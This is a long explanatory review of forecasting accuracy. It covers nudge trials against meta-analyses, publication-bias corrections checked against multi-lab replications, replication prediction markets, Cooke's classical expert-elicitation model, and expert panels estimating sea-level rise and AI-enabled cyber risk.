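DellaVigna and Linos think the 1.4-point effect probably understates the potential of behavioural science, partly because the units could rarely change defaults. In the one default trial they excluded, which covered 1.3 million people, two nudges raised take-up by 9 and 11 points.

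### Why most forecasters guessed too high

The 237 forecasters were recruited through email lists and Twitter. About half were academics or graduate students, and 28 worked in nudge units. They read a description of both sets of trials, learned that about 17% of people in the government control groups took the desired action, and predicted the average effect in each set.

The forecasters' median was 6 points for the journal papers, not far below the actual 8.7, and 4 points for the government trials. They expected the effect to be a third smaller in government, but it was about five sixths smaller. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that people extrapolated from the results they knew best. Researchers read journals, and may have assumed that journals leave out fewer failures than they do. Averaging forecasts doesn't cancel an error the forecasters share, and averaging their forecast with the uncorrected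 literature would have made the estimate for government trials worse.

Forecasters with more direct experience were more accurate. The median forecast was 5 points among researchers who had never run a field experiment, 3.5 among those who had run at least five, and 1.95 among the nudge-unit staff. The staff had seen many unpublished trials, although as far as DellaVigna and Linos know, neither unit had calculated its own average. But the staff's advantage was limited to their own setting, and their guess of 3.3 points for the journal papers was much too low.

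The practitioners' median forecast was about 40% too high, and a single answer can't establish calibration, so the working paper is too generous in describing them as "almost perfectly calibrated". It is also unclear whether experience helps people identify the more effective nudges. Each forecaster also predicted the effects of three specific nudges from a set of 14. The median predictions rose only weakly with the actual effects, and the correlation was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters.

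### Behavioural scientists against simple rules

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared these forecasts and four other sets, from 640 people in all, with very crude rules. For the government trials, the rule was to predict that every nudge would have no effect. Its average squared error was 7.5, against 54.6 for the forecasters.

Much of the 54.6 comes from differences between individual forecasters, which averaging their forecasts would remove. But the forecasts were also too high by 3.4 points on average, and that bias alone adds more than 11 to the mean squared error. Even the crowd's average forecast would therefore have been less accurate than a forecast of zero.

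Forecasters overestimated effects in other studies too. Ninety practitioners from behavioural science companies predicted that 53 nudges would add an average of 2.5 gym visits a week, but the real gain was about one visit every six weeks. Professors and graduate students predicted that text messages would raise flu vaccination by 4.5 people per hundred, but the actual increase was 2.1. In both cases, a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate. In a fourth study, 213 economists predicted how hard people would work at a dull key-pressing task under various incentives. A straight line through the results for known rates of pay was about as accurate as their predictions. Psychologists were also too optimistic about how often published findings would replicate.

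Bowen notes that these were probably unusually hard questions, because scientists tend to study things whose answers aren't obvious. That could explain noisy forecasts, but not why they erred so consistently in the same direction. Bowen also picked the rules after the results were known. "No effect" is a useful benchmark but would be a poor basis for policy, since rewording a letter can gain 1.4 points at almost no cost.

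### The dispute over a larger meta-analysis

In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 published effects and reported an average of d = 0.43, meaning that nudges shifted outcomes by 43% of a standard deviation. They found publication bias and estimated that the average would be 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, but they presented the uncorrected 0.43 as the main result.

Two groups replied in the same journal. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11. For all nudges together, the data were about equally probable whether or not the average effect was zero, so "no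 evidence" in the title means no evidence either way. When they used all the estimates, they found strong evidence for a zero average only for nudges that give people information and for nudges about finance or prosocial behaviour.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got an average effect of −0.01 with the method that DellaVigna and Linos had adapted, and 0.07 and 0.08 with two other methods. They put more emphasis on how widely the effects vary. Under the severe-bias assumption, 95% of the studies' effects would lie within 1.00 of the 0.08 average, so some nudges could work very well and others backfire even if the average is near zero.

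The blog Data Colada objected that both the original average and the corrected one pooled studies too different to combine. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the issue was important.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) raises a more technical objection. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve, and a curve centred near zero must have almost as many negative effects as positive ones. Because about 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The published results alone can't distinguish this explanation from one in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and a minority work well.

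The government trials offer some evidence on this, because nobody could hide their results. In the supplement, DellaVigna and Linos report that 81% of the 241 nudges in their final sample had positive estimates and 19% had negative ones, including 5% that were significantly negative. In the journal papers, 8% were negative, none significantly. Journals seem to be missing some failures, but far fewer than half of the government nudges backfired. The median government nudge added 0.5 points and the mean was 1.4, which is the lopsided pattern that Replication Index describes. These are different nudges from the ones Mertens and colleagues pooled, so the comparison is only suggestive.

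Replication Index also calculates the average effect among nudges whose true effect is positive, and gets 0.26 or 0.44 depending on the model. That is a fair answer to how well nudges work when they work. But an agency planning a new nudge doesn't know in advance whether it will work, and the weak predictions for the 14 examples suggest that experts often don't know either.

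## Psychology experiments: meta-analyses, prediction markets and multi-laboratory replications

The government's nudges differed from those in the journals, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in their results came from publication bias. Psychologists have a closer comparison. Since the early 2010s, groups of laboratories have repeated well-known experiments together. They agree on one protocol, often with help from the original researchers, and preregister it, which means publishing the plan before they collect data. With dozens of laboratories taking part, chance error is small, and because they report the result whatever it is, there is little publication bias. The result is therefore a good benchmark for both meta-analyses and forecasts.

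A multi-laboratory replication measures only one version of the experiment, and results can vary between laboratories even when they all follow the same protocol. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) note in *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* that 8 of the 16 effects in the first Many Labs project varied significantly between sites. But Olsson-Collentine and colleagues examined 68 effects from 13 such projects and found little variation overall.

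### Fifteen effects measured both ways

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, compared the two methods on 15 effects that had been studied with both. One was the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcome is worded as a gain or as a loss. The meta-analytic estimate was significantly larger than the replication estimate for 12 of the 15 effects, and on average across all 15 it was nearly three times as large.

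They also tried three standard corrections for publication bias: a selection model, the kind DellaVigna and Linos used for nudges; trim-and-fill, which adds the studies that seem to be missing; and PET-PEESE, which extrapolates to a study with no chance error. None closed the gap. In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) later ran these and other methods on the same 15 effects, including their own method, which averages 36 models, as Maier and colleagues did for nudges.

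The replications found a statistically significant effect in 8 of the 15 cases. In the table, a false alarm is an effect that a method detected and the replication did not, and a miss is the reverse. The typical error is the root mean square difference from the replication, in standard deviations.

| Method | Average size relative to replications | Typical error | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
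| Random-effects average, uncorrected | 2.6 times | 0.31 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 8 |
| Trim-and-fill | 2.3 times | 0.26 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| Selection model (three parameters) | 2.2 times | 0.25 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| PET-PEESE | 1.3 times | 0.26 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Average of 36 models | 1.2 times | 0.16 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 8 |

The uncorrected meta-analyses found a significant effect every time, so their significance tests could not distinguish the effects that would replicate from the rest. PET-PEESE brought the average effect size much closer to the replication average, but it missed half of the effects that the replications confirmed, and its individual estimates were about as far off as those from trim-and-fill.

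The 36-model average did best, but it had so few false alarms and misses because it gave no firm verdict on 12 of the 15 effects. The estimates from an earlier version of the method had been about twice the size of the replications'. Bartoš and colleagues then added PET-PEESE, partly because PET-PEESE had done well in Kvarven's comparison, so the 15 effects were not a fresh test of the new version.

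### How much publication bias can explain

Kvarven and colleagues concluded that the corrections don't fully remove publication bias. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, replied that this reasoning is circular. If the meta-analyses and the replications measured different quantities, even a perfect correction for publication bias would leave a gap between their estimates.

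They tested this under a worst-case assumption about publication bias. For the 13 of 15 effects where it was possible, they removed every statistically significant result in the expected direction from the meta-analysis, leaving only studies whose publication could not have been helped by a preference for significant findings. The average estimate fell from 0.39 standard deviations to 0.17, so publication bias could explain a large part of the gap. But in 8 of the 13 cases, the remaining estimate was still larger than the replication result.

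This is good evidence that something else contributed, but it relies on Lewis and colleagues' assumption that researchers and journals select on significance and direction and otherwise ignore the size of the estimate. If they also prefer results that just miss significance to clear failures, the estimates in the published insignificant studies are inflated too, and the true worst case is worse than the one tested.

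Lewis and colleagues also suggest that meta-analyses and replications may measure different things. In one of the 15 experiments, people imagine a friendly meeting with a member of another group, then say how willing they are to have a real one. The original study asked non-Muslim British students about British Muslims. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites also asked about Muslims, although prejudice against Muslims probably differs across the nine countries involved. The researchers in the meta-analysis had each chosen a group that suited their own setting. A meta-analysis may therefore estimate how well an effect works when researchers adapt the experiment to their participants, while a replication may estimate how well one fixed version works across settings. Lewis and colleagues also suggest that researchers with more at stake may take more care to make the procedure work.

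There is some direct evidence that details matter. Lewis and a colleague repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, against 1.49 in the original. After several rounds of eliminating small differences between their method and the original, they got 0.71. But researchers have looked for signs that expert experimenters get better replication results and found none. Olsson-Collentine's finding also counts somewhat against this explanation, because if effects depended strongly on the local population, a fixed protocol should produce quite different results in different laboratories. Lewis and colleagues call their explanations speculative.

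Lewis and colleagues make a stronger case that the meta-analyses were informative despite the bias. Effects with larger meta-analytic estimates also had larger replication results, with a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.90). The best-fitting line multiplies the meta-analytic estimate by 0.80 and subtracts 0.18, so an estimate of 0.40 corresponds to a replication result of about 0.14. The line is a rough guide at best, because it was fitted after the fact to only 15 points. Lewis and colleagues also estimated how widely the true effects vary within each meta-analysis. In the median case, about 20% of the true effects were no larger than the replication result. A reader who looked at the whole range of effects would have been less surprised by the replications than one who looked only at the average.

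Li and colleagues tried to turn this into a forecasting method. They took the strength of publication bias from other meta-analyses in developmental psychology, where significant results were about 4.7 times as likely to be published, rather than estimating it from the studies at hand. They tested the method on two replications with infants, and the lead author made the forecasts without seeing the replication results.

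The first replication tested babies' preference for the sing-song speech that adults use with them. The uncorrected meta-analytic estimate of 0.69 was higher than 89% of the 104 replication results, by 0.36 on average. An ordinary selection model had raised the estimate to 0.92, whereas the assumed correction reduced the average excess to 0.06. The second replication tested whether babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. There, the correction reduced the average excess only from 0.30 to 0.24, and the 95% prediction intervals contained about 85% of the results. Outside information about publication bias clearly helped in the first case but barely in the second, and the figure of 4.7 came from only five meta-analyses.

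### Forecasting which findings will replicate

Several replication projects also asked crowds to forecast the results, usually on the simpler question of whether the replication would find a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Participants, who are mostly researchers, can read the original paper and the replication plan. They give a probability for each study in a survey, then trade in a prediction market.

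*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts of whether 103 findings from four such projects would replicate. If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right for 75 findings, or 73%. The average survey answer was right for 66%. A conference poster by Gordon (2019) gives Brier scores of 0.192 for the markets and 0.205 for the surveys, against 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. The correlation with the outcomes was 0.58 for market prices and 0.56 for survey answers, so trading was only slightly better than asking people.

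The forecasters were too optimistic, as the nudge forecasters had been. The average market price was 14 percentage points above the actual replication rate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reports that the markets were right 90% of the time when they predicted failure and 65% of the time when they predicted success. A low price in such a market is therefore more reliable than a high one.

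One of the four projects was Many Labs 2, covered in *Predicting replication outcomes in the Many Labs 2 study* (Forsell, Viganola and colleagues, 2019). Psychologists forecast the outcomes of 24 replications, and the markets were right about 75% of them. The psychologists also forecast each replication's effect size relative to the original, and here the surveys were more accurate than the markets. This is the closest these projects came to having a crowd estimate a size, but the forecasters started from a published figure and had to judge only how far it would shrink.

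Two later studies had weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered classic findings that students and early-career researchers tried to replicate online. The markets and the surveys each correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes (64%), while always predicting success would have been right for 16. The correlation between market prices and outcomes was 0.43, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.69. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar correlation of 0.48 for survey forecasts of 26 experiments.

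Much of the markets' skill seems to come from information in the original paper. Gordon and colleagues tried a rule that forecasts a successful replication if the original p-value was below 0.005 and a failure otherwise. According to Replication Index, the rule was right about 74 of the 103 findings, one fewer than the markets. In a regression with both predictors, each added something to the other, so the traders had information beyond the p-value. But trading showed no benefit in a project on covid-19 research. According to *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the market's opening prices, which were based on the original p-values, were correct for 76% of the claims, and the final prices for 69%. That gap is too small to show that trading made the forecasts worse.

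### Too little overlap for a direct contest

Only about half a dozen of Kvarven's 15 effects also appear in the forecasting projects, mostly through Many Labs 2. That is too few to show whether meta-analyses or crowds are better, and the two methods were also used to answer different questions.

One shared effect is a link between people's politics and the moral values they emphasise. The replication found an effect half as large as the meta-analysis implied, and none of the methods that Bartoš and colleagues plotted for this effect came close to the replication result. *Estimation Pub bias*, an online reanalysis of Kvarven's data, reports that one regression-based correction moved the estimate further from that result, because the more precise studies showed larger effects. A trader who bet that this finding would replicate would have won, but the bet would not have shown how far the meta-analysis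 overstated the effect.

The meta-analyses and the markets can be compared only roughly on whether an effect would replicate, because they covered different sets of effects. The uncorrected meta-analyses were correct for 8 of Kvarven's 15 effects (53%), and those corrected with PET-PEESE were correct for 10 (67%). The markets were correct for 73% of the 103 findings. The markets were probably at least as good as the meta-analyses at telling which findings would replicate, but 15 effects are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

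### SCORE: groups, markets and algorithms

The largest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to education. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the usual standard, and that the median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

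Two teams collected human judgments on 3,000 of the papers. Replication Markets used surveys that rewarded accuracy, followed by prediction markets. The other team, repliCATS, used a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate"), in which small groups look into a claim and discuss it, each person gives a probability, and a formula combines the answers. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes an earlier trial of the procedure.

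*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both teams' forecasts against 37 replications with large samples. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%, a difference of about two claims, so the order could easily reverse in another sample. Both teams had a median score of 0.76 on a measure of ranking, which means that a claim that replicated had about a 76% chance of being rated higher than one that failed. Random guessing would give 50%. Group discussion and trading apparently drew out about the same amount of information.

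The three automated systems that SCORE funded did worse than the human experts. One was a prediction market whose traders were all software. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems reproduced the spread of human ratings to a modest degree but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that didn't. One possible reason is that the teams designed them to predict the experts' ratings, which are right only about 70% of the time.

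Automated methods have since improved. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated SCORE's replications, launched a public contest for them in 2025. Its *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the 10 teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25, while the best model from each of the 15 teams in the second round did. The median on the ranking measure rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. The human teams scored higher, at 0.76, but on different claims. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti and colleagues, 2026) found that markets combining people and software agents did as well as or better than markets of agents alone, with a few exceptions.

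### Forecasting without a published result

In nearly all of these studies, forecasters predicted whether a published result would hold up, and they could see its p-value and sample size and judge how plausible it was. Success at this is only weak evidence that forecasters can estimate something nobody has yet measured.

In another DARPA programme, researchers ran markets and surveys on 22 new hypotheses that had no original study. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports little evidence that the 39 participants could forecast the results. A likely reason is that they had no original p-values to use, though the sample was small and the participants also had to forecast an unfamiliar kind of statistical test. Surveys of experts have successfully forecast some other new results, so the failure may be partly specific to markets.

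A forecast that a study will replicate gives little information about the size of the effect, even when the forecasters can read the paper. In Holzmeister's study, survey forecasts correlated with almost every measure of successful replication. The main exception was whether the new effect size fell within the range that the original study predicted. The participants had forecast only significance, so this wasn't a forecasting error. But somebody who needs the size of a benefit or harm can't get it from a high market price. In SCORE, the replication effect was smaller than the original in about 80% of the papers where the two could be compared.

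## Structured expert elicitation: its record, and its use on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Forecasters in the replication markets could read a published result before betting on it, but engineers and climate scientists sometimes need a number for something nobody has measured. They may then question a small panel of specialists under fixed rules. Mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method that also tests the specialists, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

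In this method, the analyst asks each expert about the unknown quantity and about perhaps ten others from the same field whose true values the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. Each expert's answers to these calibration questions determine how much their opinion of the unknown quantity counts.

### How the classical model weights experts

Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. These divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values fall into the bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

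The calibration score compares those shares with what happened. With N for the number of questions, s for the share of true values that landed in a bin and p for the expected share, the analyst adds up over the four bins

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that large by chance. That probability is the score. The *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, from a study of fish that might settle in Lake Erie, describes it as a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probabilities are accurate. A score near zero means that bad luck is an implausible excuse.

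The information score measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers and the true value, usually extended by 10% at each end. The score is Σ p ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives to a bin and r is the share of the range that the bin covers. It's zero for an expert who spreads the probability evenly over the range, and it rises as the intervals narrow.

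Suppose Maria and Tom answer ten calibration questions. One asks how many months a past project took, which was 3. Maria answers 1, 4 and 8, and Tom answers 9, 10 and 11. The answers run from 1 to 11, so the range is 0 to 12. Maria's bins cover 1, 3, 4 and 4 months of it, which gives her an information score of 0.28. Tom's cover 9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives him 1.36. For simplicity, assume these are also their averages over all ten questions.

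| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5th percentile and the median | 5 | 2 |
| Between the median and the 95th percentile | 4 | 3 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information score | 0.28 | 1.36 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Weight | 91% | 9% |

The analyst then averages their distributions for the unknown quantity, giving Maria's 91% of the weight. Tom's answers are almost five times as informative, but his calibration score is about fifty times lower. Calibration usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ by powers of ten and information scores usually differ by a factor of a few. An expert therefore can't gain influence just by giving narrow ranges. Analysts often also give no weight to anyone below a minimum calibration score.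 A minimum of 0.05 would exclude Tom.

### Delphi and IDEA

Other procedures rely on feedback among the experts instead of test questions. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately and write down their reasons, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. In *Scalable Delphi*, a paper on replacing the experts with AI models, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months. They also cite a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that involved several hundred experts and took several years.

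IDEA, the procedure that the repliCATS groups used, is a modified Delphi. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the true value lies within that range. The experts then hold a discussion, mainly to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and answer again. They don't have to agree. Organisers can add calibration questions to either procedure, but neither requires them.

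### The record on questions with known answers

Classical-model studies include calibration questions, so they have produced an unusually large record of how well experts judge their own uncertainty. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) covers 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, conventionally defined as a calibration score of at least 0.05.

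That is a low bar with ten questions. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth six times out of ten, with the misses split evenly between too high and too low, still passes with a score of 0.10. At five out of ten, the score is 0.014 and the expert fails. An expert whose intervals always contain the truth can also fail. If the truth is below the median nine times out of ten, the score is 0.024. So the result doesn't give a hit rate, but most of these experts were probably badly overconfident, biased in one direction, or both.

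Combining the experts works better, but how to combine them is disputed. In the same 33 studies, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison favours performance weights, because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and scores the combination on the rest. With weights set on 80% of the questions, performance weights still had the better overall score in 26 of the 33 studies. They won because the performance-weighted combination was about twice as informative, although the equal-weight combination was better calibrated on the held-back questions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might reasonably prefer equal weights.

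Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, held back one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and scored the combination on the question held back. Both performance weights and equal weights beat relying on the single best expert, but performance weights no longer clearly beat equal weights. Cooke objects that this test is biased against his method, and the example shows why. Holding back the question about the project, which Tom got badly wrong, raises his calibration score on the other nine from 0.014 to 0.063, and his weight from 9% to about 30%. The test then scores the combination on the project question, where Tom does the most damage.

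Every way of splitting the questions has some problem of this kind. If the analyst sets the weights on only a few questions, they can't tell good experts from bad ones, and if they hold back only a few, they can hardly measure calibration. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several other authors' attempts at validation on an earlier database of studies. Cooke and his collaborators assembled that database and have done much of the validation, so more work by outsiders would be valuable.

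Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) also tested single best guesses, comparing several methods with a plain average of the experts' medians. Averaging the experts' whole distributions and taking the median of the result improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights. Part of the gain therefore requires ranges but no test questions. The ranges help because an expert who is very unsure has less influence on the middle of the combined distribution.

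Even if weighting experts by performance adds little, calibration questions let the analyst check whether the panel as a whole deserves trust.

### Ice sheets: a panel and a formal assessment

Sea-level rise is a rare case where a scored panel and a large formal review of the literature estimated the same quantity. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will add to sea level, and combined their answers using the classical model. For 2100, the combined median was 26 cm with 2°C of warming and 51 cm with 5°C, and the 95th percentiles were 81 cm and 178 cm. Bamber and colleagues then added projections for warming oceans and mountain glaciers to get total sea-level rise.

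The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its own ranges in 2021. Its "likely" ranges are meant to have at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, so the fair comparison is with the middle two thirds of the experts' distribution.

| Total rise by 2100 | Expert panel | IPCC likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Lower warming (panel 2°C, IPCC about 1.8°C) | 49 to 98 cm | 32 to 62 cm |
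| High warming (panel 5°C, IPCC about 4.4°C) | 79 to 174 cm | 63 to 101 cm |

The two ranges differ mainly in which processes they include. The IPCC's likely ranges cover only processes in which it has at least medium confidence, which in practice means those that models can represent and on which the evidence broadly agrees. The experts could also give weight to poorly understood instabilities that might make parts of the ice sheets retreat much faster. The panel also assumed slightly more warming, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

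The IPCC stated that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out with very high emissions. It also published a separate low-confidence projection with an upper end of 160 cm, compared with 101 cm in its main projection. The low-confidence projection drew partly on the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues, so the agreement between them isn't independent support for the elicitation.

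Nobody will know for decades which range was better, and the experts' calibration scores may not show how well they can forecast the ice sheets to 2100. Lorenz and Fritz also put the ice-sheet questions to panels of five experts simulated by an AI model. For 2050 with high warming, the AI panels' medians were about 6.5 cm, against 12 cm for the human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz gave one AI model observations from after 2018, its medians fell by a further 11% to 28%. This is weak evidence that the human panel's numbers were too high, because the original study may have been in the AI models' training data and their estimates were lower than the human panel's even without the new observations.

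### From benchmark results to criminal uplift

Researchers have also used structured expert elicitation to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. Many tests measure whether an AI system can solve set problems, but regulators care about how much extra damage follows. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked security experts to relate test results to that damage in a two-hour pilot workshop.

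The organisers used Cybench, a set of 40 problems from hacking competitions, which they could rank by how long the fastest human team took. They showed the experts a problem, asked them to assume it was the hardest one an AI system could solve, and asked how likely a criminal group with that system would be to succeed in creating malicious software. The experts started from a figure of 25% for a group without AI, which professional forecasters had given in another study. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI systems of the time, and to 40–65% for a system that could solve the hardest problems.

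These figures rest on only five experts. Of twenty invited, seven answered everything, and the organisers dropped two of those for misreading the question. The remaining five worked in two groups that reached different conclusions. On the fourth of the five problems, one group's final answers were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both answers in the other group were 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from a system this capable. The second thought that competition problems are too tidy to resemble real criminal work.

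The discussions seem to have produced agreement within each group but not between the groups. The first group's answers to that problem had ranged from 40% to 60% before its members talked. An organiser who had run only one group would have seen a narrow spread and probably concluded that the experts were fairly sure.

The experts also saw the problems in order of difficulty, and some said this made them feel they should raise their estimate each time, which may account for part of the rise.

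### The nine risk models

Most of the same team, led by the non-profit SaferAI, then built nine models, each for one type of criminal or state attack (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The team used past data to estimate what each factor would be without AI, and then asked how it would change with increasingly capable AI systems.

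Human experts did this last step for only one model, on ransomware attacks against small companies. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The model had ten components, and the experts had to consider five levels of AI ability for each, which could mean up to 50 estimates with ranges. They followed the IDEA procedure, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's online summary of the project, this single scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

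The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI system became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the quantities affect the result just as much as the probabilities, since the model multiplies them all together. If each of the four factors is double its true value, the total is sixteen times too high.

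Some answers made little sense. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. That could be defensible if the expert thought the benchmark uninformative, but it didn't fit the pattern of the other answers.

The team also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The rank correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. Murray and colleagues point out that this tests consistency with the group, not accuracy, and that the whole group might be far from the truth.

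To combine the answers, the team drew simulated values from one expert at a time, choosing each expert equally often. This equal weighting lets a few extreme answers strongly affect the average. If eight experts think that AI doubles the damage and a ninth thinks it multiplies the damage by 100, the average is a thirteenfold increase, though eight of the nine expect a twofold one. Something similar happened in the ransomware model, where the average increase in risk was above the 75th percentile of the distribution.

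For the other eight models, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists in place of the human panel. On the ransomware model, which had both human and AI estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Claude's answers also implied that the AI systems of late 2025 would reduce the total risk in two of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues trace this partly to Claude giving narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original data had, which leaves out the most expensive outcomes and lowers the average. They advise against using the numbers directly for decisions.

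### One big question or many small ones

In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a reader argued that the team should have asked the experts directly how much damage a given AI system would cause in a year. Multiplying many small estimates leaves out things that could change the answer completely. For example, if attacks become very profitable, far more people may attempt them, and companies that lose a lot of money may improve their defences. Experts who agree on the small questions might still reject how the organisers combined them, and the final range would not reflect that disagreement.

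The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, though they often interpret even these differently. With one broad question, each expert might picture a different scenario, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts. The team cited three studies, from 1988 to 1996, which found that breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. It acknowledged that it didn't know whether the estimates are still better once the parts are multiplied together, and that it had lacked the resources to compare the two approaches.

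The reader's objection seems stronger for estimating total risk, and the team's reply stronger for finding where the risk comes from. A defender who wants to know which stage of an attack to guard can learn something from a model whose total is wrong. There are few models to compare this one with, according to GovAI, a research organisation that published its own in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*.

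### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries and questioned them in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated only those they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. Experts rated a risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

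The panel's average probability of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks was 21% (95% interval 15% to 28%) if governments and companies take no additional measures, and 12% if they take cost-effective precautions. Without additional measures, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

The interval describes only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the whole group might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues warn that their panellists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They report that the estimates agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but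 by that standard an estimate of 2% would agree with one of 20%.

The answers are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this calculation, because the risks overlap and the panel never estimated the combined probability. Asking for that estimate would have been a useful check, since an expert who gives 10% to many separate catastrophes but 15% to any catastrophe has to revise some of those estimates.

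The definition of a catastrophe also covers very different outcomes. A loss of $100 billion is much more likely than a million deaths, and the worst level also included damage to democracy and civil rights. Two experts who both answered 20% may have had different events in mind, so the ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages.

### Were these panels tested?

The pilot workshop, the ransomware panel and the Delphi study did not report how their experts did on questions with known answers. Most experts in the classical-model studies failed such a test, so there is no good reason to take the AI panels' ranges at face value.

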